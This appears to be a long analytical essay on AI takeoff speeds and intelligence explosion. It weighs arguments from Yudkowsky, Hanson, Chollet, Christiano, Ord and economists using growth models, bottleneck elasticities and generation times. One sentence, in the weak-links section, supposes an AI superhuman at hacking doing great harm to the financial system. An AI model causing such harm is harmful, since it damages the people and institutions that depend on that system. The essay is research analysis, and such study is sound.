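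Speed is especially valuable because some thoughts have to come after others. Nobody could invent the transistor until someone had discovered electricity, and doubling the number of inventors wouldn't have changed the order. A brain can perform only about a hundred sequential steps per second, although billions of neurons work in parallel. An ordinary 2013 processor performed about 100 trillion sequential steps a day. By comparison, a conversation that ran without pause for 150,000 years, with a new remark every five seconds, would contain about one trillion remarks.

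Faster thinking doesn't speed up physical processes. Some laboratories already sell custom-made proteins within 72 hours, but a mind a million times faster than ours would experience that wait as about 8,000 years. Yudkowsky writes that doubling the speed of every astronomer would just leave them twice as frustrated about telescope time. He believes instruments aren't the scarce resource in most fields, because if they were, laboratories wouldn't usually close at night. This is suggestive, but a closed laboratory may still be waiting on an experiment, since cells keep growing in an incubator overnight.

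Faster researchers would also have more reason to build faster instruments, which help little while people are the slow part. But building instruments takes time too, and Yudkowsky compares this delay to the delayed neutrons in Fermi's reactor. He thought it might be short, since an AI that could predict the structures of proteins might soon design molecular machines. DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved structure prediction for single proteins in 2020, but the kind of molecular machines he described have not followed. AlphaFold is a specialized program, so this doesn't refute a claim about a broadly superhuman mind, but it shows that much work can remain after the thinking part of a problem is solved.

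Yudkowsky expects better-organized minds to matter most, larger or faster ones less, and additional minds of the same kind least. To illustrate the last point, he cites a 1999 chess match between Garry Kasparov and a team of more than 50,000 people on the internet, who voted on each move with advice from young chess stars. The team played far better than its strongest members could have alone, but Kasparov won after 62 moves. Yudkowsky later added that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions during the game, which makes the result much less informative.

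Yudkowsky sees the same weakness in science. The number of scientists grew enormously, yet the world doesn't seem to him to have changed more from 1970 to 2010 than from 1930 to 1970. Bloom and colleagues take similar evidence to show that ideas get harder to find. Yudkowsky puts more weight on crowding, poor institutions and the difficulty of transferring skills between people, which in the idea production function means a low λ or a falling α. He calls this guesswork outside his field. If he is right, machines that could copy skills directly might benefit much more from greater numbers than people do.

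### Engineers, evolution and lucky planets

Yudkowsky thinks a problem is more likely to be hard for evolution and easy for engineers than the reverse. His example is the wheel. Evolution has almost never produced a freely rotating wheel, because a half-finished one is useless and selection can't plan ahead. Engineers can imagine the whole design, so he expects each step to be easier for them than it was for evolution, although evolution has a head start of hundreds of millions of years.

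This doesn't tell us how hard the steps are relative to each other. Engineers might spend 80 years matching *Homo erectus* and another 90 reaching *Homo sapiens*, even if both steps are easier for them than for evolution. Yudkowsky would find that astonishing, because humans share most of their brain anatomy with chimpanzees and he sees no reason for the last small part to be unusually hard. But the argument assumes that engineers would build minds in roughly the order evolution did, whereas a chess program surpasses any human player without having the abilities of a mouse.

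Observer selection raises a different doubt. Intelligence may be extraordinarily unlikely to evolve, but any intelligent observers will find that it evolved on their own planet. Our history could therefore make the evolution of intelligence look easier than it was.

If many people each have five hours to pick five locks, and every lock takes far longer than five hours on average, a few people will still get lucky and open them all. Those few will spend about an hour on each lock, whether it usually takes ten hours or a hundred. In the same way, very improbable steps in evolution should be spread fairly evenly across a planet's history. The origin of complex cells, which took about a billion years, fits this pattern. The few million years between apes and humans are too short to fit it, so Yudkowsky argues that this period is unlikely to have included a very improbable step. Earlier evolution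 may well have included one, which makes the hominid period safer to use for comparison.

### How much faster culture changes than genes

People can also adapt by learning from each other, without genetic change. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, rejects a popular argument that builds on this. The argument is that evolution produced minds whose abilities then grew much faster than evolution could improve them, so AI training might produce systems whose abilities outpace training in the same way. This assumes that cultural change is far faster than genetic change, an assumption we can check for some traits.

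Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, compared 573 rates of change in human artefacts with 503 in animal bodies. The artefacts included arrowheads, clay pipes, cooking pots, window glass and longhouses. He measured both in darwins, the change in the natural logarithm of a trait's size per million years. If the walls of a pot become 10 percent thicker over a century, they change at about 950 darwins.

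The measured rate of change depends heavily on the time between measurements. Suppose potters thicken their pots by 5 percent over ten years and then return to the old design over the next ten. An archaeologist with pots from the start and the middle finds rapid change, while one with pots from the start and the end finds none. Evolution over a few years also can't continue in one direction for long, because a bird's beak, for example, has to remain usable. *An integrated model of gene-culture coevolution of language mediated by phenotypic plasticity* (2018) illustrates that rates stay the same at every interval only when change is directional. Archaeologists have more closely spaced finds from recent centuries, so recent culture can appear to change faster than ancient culture even if it doesn't.

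Perreault therefore compared typical rates over equal intervals:

| Time between measurements | Typical change in artefacts | Typical change in animal bodies | Ratio of rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a month | 1% | 1% | 1 |
| 1 year | 2.2% | 1.5% | 1.5 |
| 1,000 years | 42% | 6% | 5.7 |

Culture changed faster than biology evolved, but by a smaller margin than the history of technology might suggest. It was also faster when measured per generation instead of per year. Human generations are about 20 years apart, yet people's tools can change as quickly as the bodies of animals that live for months.

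The margin is modest largely because of the traits Perreault chose. He included only simple dimensions such as length and thickness, so a narrower arrowhead counts as change, but the switch from bows to rifles doesn't. Individual traits also change at very different rates. Darwin's finches change measurably from year to year, while Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years. His measure also counts changes that aren't improvements, such as a wider pot. His results support the claim that culture can change faster than genes, but they don't measure how fast useful knowledge grows.

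Human genetic change has continued, and Yudkowsky cites a claim by John Hawks and colleagues that it may have become a hundred times faster since farming began. Much of this change probably affected digestion and skin colour, and he doubts that it explains more than a little of modern technology.

### A gain that may only happen once

Culture creates a problem for the evolutionary argument. Humans have reached the Moon and chimpanzees have not, but humans are also far more numerous and can pass on what they learn. Crediting more of the achievement to shared knowledge leaves less to credit to the individual brain. Joseph Henrich and Michael Muthukrishna, who study cultural evolution, emphasize that people owe most of their technology to cumulative culture and that no individual could have invented it alone.

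If so, the great gain may have come from crossing a threshold, and a species can gain language only once. A mind somewhat better than ours might then be only somewhat more useful, instead of surpassing us as we surpass chimpanzees. The ability to grasp abstractions that chimpanzees can't, such as the number thirty-seven, may be another threshold that we have already crossed.

Yudkowsky replies that every advance is a one-time gain, including the steam engine, which other inventions followed. He doubts that such a young species has already passed every important threshold. Some that seem to lie ahead are minds that can copy themselves, rewrite their own workings, or carry out very long chains of reasoning without error. He adds that even for communication, humans may be only 1 percent of the way past the threshold, since the printing press came long after speech and writing and still seems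 to have brought enormous gains.

He also gives the best answer to this, which is that moving from no shared knowledge to a little might matter more than moving from a little to perfect sharing. A thousand people who share 1 percent of what they know could outdo 100 million who share nothing, but a thousand who share everything might still do worse than 100 million who share 1 percent.

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, discusses the arithmetic of copying skills in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, drawing on work by Hannah Lewis and Kevin Laland. If each learner has a 90 percent chance of copying a skill correctly, it passes through an average of ten people before someone gets it wrong. At 95 percent it passes through twenty, and at 99 percent a hundred. The benefit of better copying therefore grows as copying approaches perfection, which supports Yudkowsky's view. However, books already preserve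 facts and instructions almost perfectly. People are still bad at copying the ability to use them, so machines that could copy expertise would gain most there.

A reader of Ngo's post adds that skills differ in difficulty. A small improvement in copying might suddenly let people pass on house-building but not yet metalwork, so the number of skills a society keeps could rise gradually even if each one arrives abruptly.

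### What evolution was selecting for

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who argues in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that AI progress will be more gradual, objects to the comparison with chimpanzees on other grounds. In a passage quoted in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, he points out that evolution was not mainly selecting chimpanzees for technology, science or the accumulation of culture. Simple changes might have made them much better at all three, but little selection pressure favored those changes.

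A chimpanzee that teaches its neighbours to crack nuts, for example, helps the group but may have no more offspring than before. Selection also can't favour a skill for its usefulness to descendants a thousand generations later. When other changes made culture worth having, abilities that had developed for other purposes suddenly became useful for technology. A reader of Ngo's post compares this to a physicist who learns abstract algebra remarkably fast because of years spent on related mathematics, not because algebra itself involves a sudden leap.

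AI developers test their systems on useful work from the beginning, so Christiano thinks they would find the simple improvements early and that systems well below human ability would already be valuable. Growth is still dramatic in his "slow" scenario, which AI Impacts records as world output doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year. He gives a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

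Ngo isn't convinced that evolution overlooked culture. Animals have evolved other behaviour that helps their companions, often starting with close relatives, and language could have begun the same way. He gives very rough probabilities for three explanations of why other species lack advanced culture. It may become useful only once a species is already capable in other ways (40 percent), selection may have neglected it because the benefits go to others (45 percent), or the necessary skills may be too complex to evolve easily (15 percent). One could distinguish the first two, in a thought experiment, by breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilization and seeing whether they improve steadily or stay unimpressive until a sudden leap.

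Christiano's objection weakens the case for a sudden jump more than the case for high returns. If evolution produced scientists while selecting for something else, it did little to optimize scientific ability, and people who aim at it directly may do better. But that doesn't settle how abruptly the results would arrive.

The comparison also can't show which human trait made the difference. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* warns against assuming that an unusual trait of modern people, such as children's capacity to absorb knowledge, started the process. Chihuahuas differ from wolves in many ways, but those differences don't explain why people began to domesticate wolves. Long childhoods and a talent for imitation may likewise have developed after culture became important.

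### Hanson's growth modes

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, prefers to set aside theories of intelligence and look at how fast things grew. In Hanson (1998), *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, he describes history as a few long periods of steady growth, each far faster than the one before. A revision from May 2000 gives these estimates, based on brain size for animals and on world output for the rest:

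| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Faster than the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140-fold |

Hanson suggests that a faster growth mode may need an economy of a certain size, density or technical level before it can start. It then grows at its own rate inside the old economy, too small to notice, until it dominates. For example, the number of scientific journals doubled about every 15 years from 1750, when world output still took about a century to double. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour, so it replaced hunting fairly abruptly. Industry and farming helped each other, so the transition to industry was slower. Because of this slower transition,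 his equation dates the dominance of industry to 2020 and gives industry a doubling time of six years, although the actual economy was doubling about every 15.

If the next mode is faster than industry by one of the same three ratios, the economy will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson called the precision of this estimate remarkable. Past modes are a less reliable guide to timing. Hunting lasted for about nine doublings of world output and farming for about eight. If industry had lasted for as many doublings, the next mode would have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Hanson still thought it might come within the next century.

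The range is narrow mostly because of the equation Hanson chose. When he simply added the growth modes together, he needed a fourth one to fit the data, with a doubling time of 58 years from about 1730, followed by industry at 15 years from 1903. The two most recent accelerations are then about 15-fold and 4-fold instead of 140-fold, and the next doubling time could be anything from about 18 days to 4 years. Both equations fit almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 percent, so the data provide little basis for preferring either.

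His forecasts changed accordingly. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) forecast a doubling time of one month to four years. His forecast was down to a couple of weeks by May 2000 and "days, not years" in the December 2000 version, then went back up to between a week and a month in 2008. World output has kept growing at about 3 percent a year, which doubles it in a little over 20 years, and there is no sign yet of it approaching the six-year doubling time in the table.

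The older figures are also weak. Hanson had 54 data points for two million years. Nobody recorded prehistoric output, so the economist Brad DeLong estimated it from population, and the earliest population estimates come from genetics. Small errors in these figures can greatly change the calculated growth rate. For example, if output appears to have quadrupled over 1,500 years, its doubling time is 750 years, but that rises to 1,060 years if the true starting level was 1.5 times the estimate. A growth modeller who commented on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* wrote that with such bad data, elaborate mathematics may be no better than informal argument.

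The main alternative to separate growth modes is a smooth curve, which would explain farming and industry as parts of one long acceleration rather than as distinct transitions. In the simplest version, growth accelerates continuously as the economy gets larger, and output becomes infinite at a certain date. The version Hanson fitted reached infinity in 2004 and had an average error of 10 percent. Other researchers have added limits to keep output finite.

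### The dispute over the reference class

Hanson defends his method as an "outside view". People forecast a project better by looking at how similar projects turned out than by reasoning from its details, which tends to make them too optimistic. In his 2008 exchange with Yudkowsky, he applied this to theories of self-improving AI. He argued that anyone can invent an abstraction such as "returns on cognitive reinvestment", and that it should prove useful on familiar problems before anyone relies on it for distant ones.

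Yudkowsky answers that the outside view works for events that closely resemble past ones, such as this year's Christmas shopping. For AI, people disagree about which past events are similar. Hanson chooses farming and industry, the futurist Ray Kurzweil chooses Moore's law, and a sceptic on an internet forum chose prophecies of a new world, which have never come true. Each choice produces a different forecast, and the outside view provides no way to tell which is right. Yudkowsky also thinks Hanson's doubling times are more precise than anyone's knowledge allows.

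Yudkowsky's deeper objection draws on the economist Robert Lucas. Before the 1970s, high inflation tended to go with low unemployment. When governments tried to exploit this pattern, employers and workers changed their expectations, and the pattern broke down. Lucas concluded that forecasters need to understand the behaviour behind a pattern before they assume it will survive a change in policy. Growth rates similarly reflect the people who do the research, so Yudkowsky expects old trends to break when machines take over that work and, for instance, speed up research on the chips they run on.

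Yudkowsky is right that a trend produced by human researchers needn't continue without them, but this shows only that the old trend is unreliable, not that growth will exceed it. The model that replaces it needs estimates of how hard research gets and how much additional thinking helps, and the hominid record provides neither. Yudkowsky concedes that complicated models are hard to fit to limited data. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds it unclear how much weight to give past trends, or whether to prefer the long record of acceleration or the recent one of slow growth.

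### What a few transitions can establish

Economic growth has sped up more than a hundredfold at least once in human history, even if the exact dates and ratios are wrong. That one case is enough to show that the steady growth of the last century isn't a law of nature. Human brains also show that a great increase in ability doesn't always need a hundredfold increase in hardware.

Estimating how likely such changes are, or how large the next would be, requires many independent cases. Hanson has three accelerations, and one of them joins brain size to world output, which are different quantities. The accelerations aren't independent, since industry couldn't have arisen without farming, or farming without human brains. He also chose them after seeing how history turned out, and someone who added language, writing and the printing press would get a different number of modes and a different forecast.

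The transitions also don't isolate the effect of thinking from other causes. Farming and industry greatly sped up growth without any known change in brains comparable to the difference between ape and human brains. *Game-Changing Innovations* describes a model in which culture alone can produce such abrupt shifts, for example when an invention allows a larger population, which then invents more. It also cautions that gaps in the archaeological record can make gradual change look sudden.

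People with modern brains lived for many thousands of years in economies that barely grew. Better brains may have been necessary for science, but they weren't enough without large populations, food surpluses and ways to store knowledge. This counts against the idea that thinking ability alone limits progress. It doesn't show how much sooner farming or industry would have come if those people had been able to think a thousand times faster, because no society has ever had that ability.

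## Models of research done by AI: when progress accelerates and when it stalls

History has no example of a whole research workforce that sped up because of its own discoveries, so forecasts of this depend on models. In some models progress dies out, and in others it becomes infinite within a few years. The models differ mainly in how quickly research gets harder, how much research capacity each advance adds, and how much of the work has to wait for something other than thought.

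### Linear progress on exponential resources

The AI researcher François Chollet offers a simple argument against an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), he estimates that the number of scientists grew about tenfold every 50 years during the 20th century. Yet physics seems to him to have advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. If exponentially growing resources bring only steady progress, he reasons, an AI that improves itself on a fixed supply of computers should stagnate. He repeated the argument in a 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*.

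The 2012 version simulates a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random value and requiring a random amount of effort between 0 and 100. Researchers arrive one after another with 100 units of effort each, and pick the most valuable set of remaining discoveries they can make with that effort. On average over 100 runs, the first researcher contributes 801 points, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this an exponential decline, although the contribution falls by 61 percent from the first researcher to the second and only 21 percent from the second to the third. Later researchers are also bound to do worse because the stock of discoveries is fixed. Chollet acknowledges that an infinite stock would give progress in proportion to effort. New fields and paradigms add to the stock, but he expects those to get harder to find in the same way.

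He makes the same assumption in his model of a self-improving AI. Suppose the AI's first discovery adds one unit of knowledge and each later discovery adds half as much as the one before. Its total knowledge never exceeds two units, so its speed levels off. Its discoveries keep shrinking, so progress falls towards zero. He concedes that progress might look exponential for a while if enough big discoveries remain.

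This claim, that knowledge about intelligence has a ceiling, is stronger than the claim that ideas get harder to find. When β is above zero in the idea production function, each advance is harder than the last, but technology never stops improving.

The historical part of the argument has a different gap. The number of physicists grew because populations, universities and budgets grew, and hardly at all because advances in physics made physicists better at their work. A self-improving AI's research effort, by contrast, would grow as a result of its own progress.

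Computer chips show how much this matters. Chip engineers doubled the transistor count every two years, so progress measured in doublings was linear while research effort grew exponentially, as in Chollet's pattern. But each doubling raised the effort needed for the next by only about 15 percent. If researchers ran on those chips and thought twice as fast after each doubling, their available effort would grow by 100 percent each time, far more than the increase needed.

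Whether progress looks linear also depends on how we measure it. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) gives the example of Elo ratings, which rank chess players, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so a steady rise in a program's rating is an exponential rise in its odds of beating a fixed opponent. Chess programs have therefore improved linearly when measured by rating and exponentially when measured by those odds.

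The same ambiguity affects Yudkowsky's pessimistic "intelligence fizzle" scenario, in which an AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gains only the logarithm of w. A million units of work bring a gain of about 13.8. If the AI adds those 13.8 units to its next million, the gain rises by about 0.00001, so reinvestment achieves almost nothing. But this assumes that a gain of 13.8 means 13.8 more units of work. If each unit of gain instead multiplied the AI's research capacity, as each extra Elo point multiplies a player's odds, logarithmic returns could still sustain rapid growth.

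Progress fed back into research effort over the very long run. Ord describes a 1993 study by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that growth over the last million years was roughly proportional to population size. The prehistoric data are poor. Better technology supported more people, who produced more technology, and growth accelerated. This feedback resembles self-improving AI more than the last century of physics does.

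In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky points to world GDP as a self-improving system that has grown exponentially. This contradicts Chollet's claim that such systems typically improve linearly, but it doesn't show that they accelerate, and the world's workforce and capital were growing too. Yudkowsky is more persuasive on Chollet's claim that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck" in designing AI. He guesses that if AI researchers thought 1,000 times faster but their computers ran no faster, they would progress only about 50 times faster, because they would have to make do with smaller experiments. The figure is a guess, but for Chollet to be right, the researchers would have to progress hardly any faster than they do now.

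### When each doubling comes faster

With the idea production function, we can work out exactly when self-improvement accelerates:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S^λ

Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and let A be the efficiency of its software. When A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort is therefore S = C × A, where C is the amount of computing power. Putting this into the equation gives:

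growth rate of A = α × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

Everything on the right-hand side except A is constant. Growth speeds up as A rises if λ is greater than β, that is, if the returns ratio r = λ/β is greater than one. If r is one, growth is exponential. If r is below one, growth slows, although A keeps rising.

Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ equal to one and a first doubling that takes two years, this gives:

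| β | r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First four doublings, in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 0.5 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 0.57 | 2, 1.1, 0.7, 0.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2, 4, 8, 16 |
| 3.4 | 0.29 | 5.3 | 2, 11, 56, 294 |

The values 0.2 and 3.4 are Bloom and colleagues' estimates for chips and for the American economy. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the value for chips leads to an explosion and the value for the economy leads to a rapid stall. Knowing that research productivity is falling therefore isn't enough to tell which will happen, unless we also know how fast it falls relative to the progress made.

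We can estimate r without knowing λ. If technology has grown at a steady rate, the rising difficulty must have just cancelled the rising effort, so β times the growth of technology equals λ times the growth of effort. Rearranging this gives:

r = λ/β = growth of technology / growth of research effort

Transistor counts doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r is about 5, well above the threshold of one. Chip research effort therefore had to grow only about a fifth as fast as the technology to sustain its pace. If effort had grown as fast as the technology, as it does when the technology supplies the researchers, it would have been far more than enough. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies this method to AI software, comparing the rate of improvement with the growth in the number of human researchers.

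The value of λ still affects the pace. If λ is three quarters, the same chip data give a β of 0.15. The returns ratio is still 5, but each doubling takes 0.66 times as long as the last instead of 0.57. λ may also be different for machines. Making researchers think faster doesn't add people who could duplicate a colleague's work, so λ could be closer to one for gains in speed than for gains in the number of researchers.

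### Why β for the economy doesn't carry over to software

The 3.4 figure describes how hard it is to raise productivity across the whole US economy, so putting it into the equation doesn't show that AI research will stall. The acceleration condition also assumes that doubling A doubles S, but doubling TFP doesn't double the number of researchers.

The condition depends on both β and how much each improvement increases research effort. Earlier, counting transistors along one edge of a chip instead of across its surface raised β from 0.2 to 0.4. The chips are the same either way, so the forecast should be too, and it is if we account for the effect on research effort. Doubling the edge count quadruples the number of transistors. If thinking speed follows the number of transistors, effort rises fourfold while difficulty rises by a factor of 1.32, so the next doubling of the edge count takes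 0.33 times as long. Two successive transistor doublings, each taking 0.57 times as long as the one before, give the same result.

Research speed could also rise less than in proportion to the transistor count. If each doubling of the count made researchers only 41 percent faster, the next doubling would still come sooner than the last, because it would be only 15 percent harder. If researchers sped up by less than 15 percent, progress would slow down.

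Software efficiency can be measured as the number of AI researchers that a given computer can run. Ord points out that the equation then models a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the researchers multiply without becoming more intelligent. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. But he warns that even with unlimited computing power, AI might remain weak in areas where current training methods do badly. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and performance may level off where no such check exists.

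### Chip researchers who run on their own chips

In Ray Solomonoff's example of computer designers who run on computers, speed becomes infinite after four years if every doubling is equally hard. With the chip industry's β of 0.2, successive doublings take 2, 1.15, 0.66 and 0.38 years and so on, which adds up to about 4.7 years. The decline in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found for chips would therefore delay that point by only about eight months.

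According to Ord, the roboticist Hans Moravec found that an explosion doesn't require exponential improvement. Suppose the first generation of machines takes two years, and the second is 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times and the tenth 100 times. Infinitely many generations would then take a total of about 3.3 years. If the second, third and tenth generations are instead 2, 3 and 10 times as fast as the first, the total time grows without limit, so there is no explosion.

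These results assume that only thinking takes time. Chip designers also have to manufacture test chips, which involves many physical steps, and build factories. If 10 days of a 100-day project can't be sped up and the other 90 are thinking, making thinking 100 times faster cuts the project to 10.9 days. The project then goes 9.2 times faster, and even instant thought would make it only 10 times faster.

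Suppose the chip researchers receive faster chips after each doubling, β is 0.2, and the fixed work gets harder at the same rate as the thinking. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes 1.3 years, and the sixth takes about six months. After that, the fixed work takes up most of the time, and its rising difficulty makes each doubling take longer than the last, until the eighteenth takes more than two years again. There is no explosion, but the first ten doublings, which multiply the number of transistors by about 1,000, take a little over eight years instead of the 20 they would have taken under Moore's law.

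The long-run result depends on whether the fixed work changes as chips advance. If it always takes 2.4 months per doubling, the doubling time falls towards 2.4 months and levels off. Growth is then exponential, but about ten times as fast as Moore's law.

### How well thinking can replace experiments

Fixed steps are often less fixed than they look. A laboratory with abundant thinking might simulate a chip instead of manufacturing it, or work out in advance which of ten experiments is worth doing. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. If T is the amount of thinking and E the amount of experimentation, both relative to today's level, research effort is:

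S = [(1 − θ) × T^ρ + θ × E^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number θ is the initial share of experiments in research. When σ is one, the formula becomes S = T^(1−θ) × E^θ. When σ is below one, thinking and experiments are poor substitutes, and more thinking can raise effort to at most (1/θ)^(σ/(1−σ)).

Here is what happens if experiments start with a share of 10 percent and stay at today's level:

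| σ | Pace with 10 times the thinking | With 100 times | With unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
| 0.5 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 7.4 | 46 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 7.9 | 63 | no limit |
| 2 | 8.7 | 83 | no limit |

The row for 0.5 matches the fixed-step arithmetic exactly. The others show why we need to know how high the ceiling is, as well as whether experiments are a bottleneck. If experiments don't increase, any σ below one eventually stops the acceleration, but the ceiling could be 2 or 10,000 times today's pace. MIRI's rebuttal criticizes the assumption that a process is harmless because it is bounded. A ceiling of 10,000 would hardly matter for decades of ordinary progress, whereas a ceiling of 2 would mean that AI researchers changed little. Yudkowsky's guess of a 50-fold gain from thinking 1,000 times faster lies between these extremes. In the fixed-step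 model, that gain implies that only about 2 percent of AI research can't speed up.

In an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, Chollet also makes a bottleneck argument: he agrees that research can accelerate but says that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. The formula supports his argument when σ is below one, but we can't tell from it how far research gets before another part becomes the bottleneck.

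Spending more can also ease some bottlenecks. Suppose a laboratory spends $90 million on researchers and $10 million on experiments, and σ is 0.5. If AI makes thinking almost free, the laboratory can spend the whole $100 million on experiments and run ten times as many. Its pace can then rise up to 100-fold, compared with 10-fold if it kept its original experiment budget. This works when the bottleneck is something the laboratory can buy more of, such as chips or test tubes, but not when it is a growing season, because planting more fields doesn't make wheat ripen sooner.

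### Weak links

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply the same reasoning to a long list of research tasks. Their model treats AI as the latest stage in the automation of tasks. Fully automating research can make growth explode, but if even a few essential tasks remain hard to improve, those tasks determine the pace of growth.

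In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) calls such tasks "weak links." Computers invert matrices extremely fast, he writes, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. In his view, growth will accelerate only after machines take over the vast majority of these tasks.

If the steps in research are fixed, most of the gains from automation would come late. Research goes twice as fast if machines do half the work instantly, ten times as fast if they do 90 percent, and a hundred times as fast if they do 99 percent. Going from 90 to 99 percent therefore adds ten times as much speed as going from 0 to 90. Someone watching the early stages could easily conclude that AI does little for research. Extrapolating from the late stages could also lead to badly wrong estimates of how soon they would arrive.

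In a paper on automation, Jones and Tonetti attribute slow acceleration largely to an elasticity of substitution below one. Even after machines take over most tasks, the work that people still do holds back output, because people improve slowly. Jones and Tonetti describe the paper as very preliminary and say its weak link is that they used ChatGPT to estimate how quickly tasks become automated.

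Charles Jones adds that weak links may bring the risks of AI sooner even as they delay its benefits. One broken link is enough to break a chain, so an AI that was superhuman at hacking could do great harm to the financial system before AI had done much for growth.

Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, reduces the effect of AI on a field to three quantities: the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. These correspond roughly to 1 − θ, T and σ in the formula above. All three can differ between software design and cancer treatment, so the same AI system could transform one and barely affect the other.

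Weak links may also constrain research less over time. If successive advances in automation cut the share of work left to people from 10 percent to 5 and then to 2.5, the maximum pace of research rises from 10 to 20 to 40 times what it would be if people did all the work. In this simple case, research effort can keep doubling along with the technology as long as each doubling also halves the human share, so the bottleneck prevents explosive growth only if automation falls behind that rate.

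### How quickly the loop can turn

The acceleration equation assumes that every improvement immediately helps to produce the next one. But developers have to finish a better AI model before it can do any research, and training it may take months. Ord calls the length of one cycle of improvement the "generation time" and argues that models of self-improvement have neglected it.

He distinguishes growth that is faster than exponential from growth that would reach infinity by a certain date, which he calls "singular." In the usual equation, where the growth of A depends on a power of A, the two always occur together. They don't if improvements arrive in steps. Suppose AI starts at level 2 and improves each year by the square of its current level. It goes from 2 to 6, then 42, then 1,806, then about 3.3 million. This is faster than exponential, but it never reaches infinity, because only a finite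 number of steps fit into any period. If AI instead improved continuously, at a yearly rate always equal to the square of its current level, it would start at 4 units a year and reach infinity within six months.

Ord proves that singular growth in such a model requires that the steps shorten fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, and that capability keeps rising without limit. The gains in capability can be any size, provided that they don't shrink too fast. Even a fixed gain per step would be enough if each step took half as long as the last. Solomonoff's designers meet both requirements because their faster chips halve the generation time.

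Some loops are much shorter than others. Ord notes that an AI might rewrite the software tools around a model within seconds, but that developing a better training process takes months and developing a new chip manufacturing method takes decades. He thinks the very short loops would soon run out of improvements if the rest of the system stayed the same. The longer ones probably have some minimum length, so he considers singular growth unlikely.

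If each generation improves on the last by a constant factor, growth becomes exponential once gener

ations can't get any shorter. Ord sketches a plausible sequence in which progress continues at its human-driven exponential rate, accelerates as AI takes over the research and shortens each generation, settles at a much faster exponential rate, and eventually levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

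Research capacity can grow very quickly without ever becoming infinite. If each generation doubles capacity and takes at least a month, capacity could still grow more than 4,000-fold in a year. For people trying to keep up with such a system, the minimum generation time matters much more than whether the equation has a singularity. Ord suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

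He also warns against reading too much into a short period of acceleration. If a measure of AI capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, growth is faster than exponential, but the measure would never reach infinity if this pattern continued. Some other measures can reach infinity without anything remarkable happening. An AI's average time between mistakes becomes infinite if it stops making mistakes on a certain kind of task, though it may still be poor at other tasks.

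Progress could also hit a ceiling well before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself. Ord lists the physical limits of silicon chips, the limits of neural networks as a type of software, and a lack of training data on subjects that people rarely write about. Chollet also assumes that discoveries run out, but here a ceiling is only one possibility, and its height is unknown. If it is a million times above the starting point, a model without a ceiling could still be accurate for most of the growth.

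### Feedback between technologies

Software on a fixed stock of computers is the simplest case, but better software could also help people design chips, and the income from AI could pay for more research. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model an economy in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. Higher output also finances further research in the model, and growth becomes explosive if the two effects together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

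So r doesn't have to exceed one in every sector. Suppose software has an r of 0.8, with λ equal to one and β equal to 1.25. Each doubling of efficiency makes the next doubling 2.38 times as hard but only doubles the number of AI researchers, so each doubling takes 19 percent longer than the last. But if better software also leads to better chips or larger budgets, and each doubling brings 25 percent more computing power, research effort rises 2.5-fold and each doubling takes 5 percent less time than the last. Software progress that would have stalled by itself then accelerates for as long as the extra computing power keeps coming.

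In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that fully automating software research and automating 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. Bottlenecks don't overturn this result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough, because the weak links disappear before they can hold back growth. The six-year figure depends on these assumptions about automation, the most demanding of which is that software research is fully automated. Ord's objection also applies, because the date of a singularity in a continuous model leaves out the minimum time that each generation takes. The simulation is better evidence that modest links between sectors can determine whether progress accelerates than it is for any particular date.

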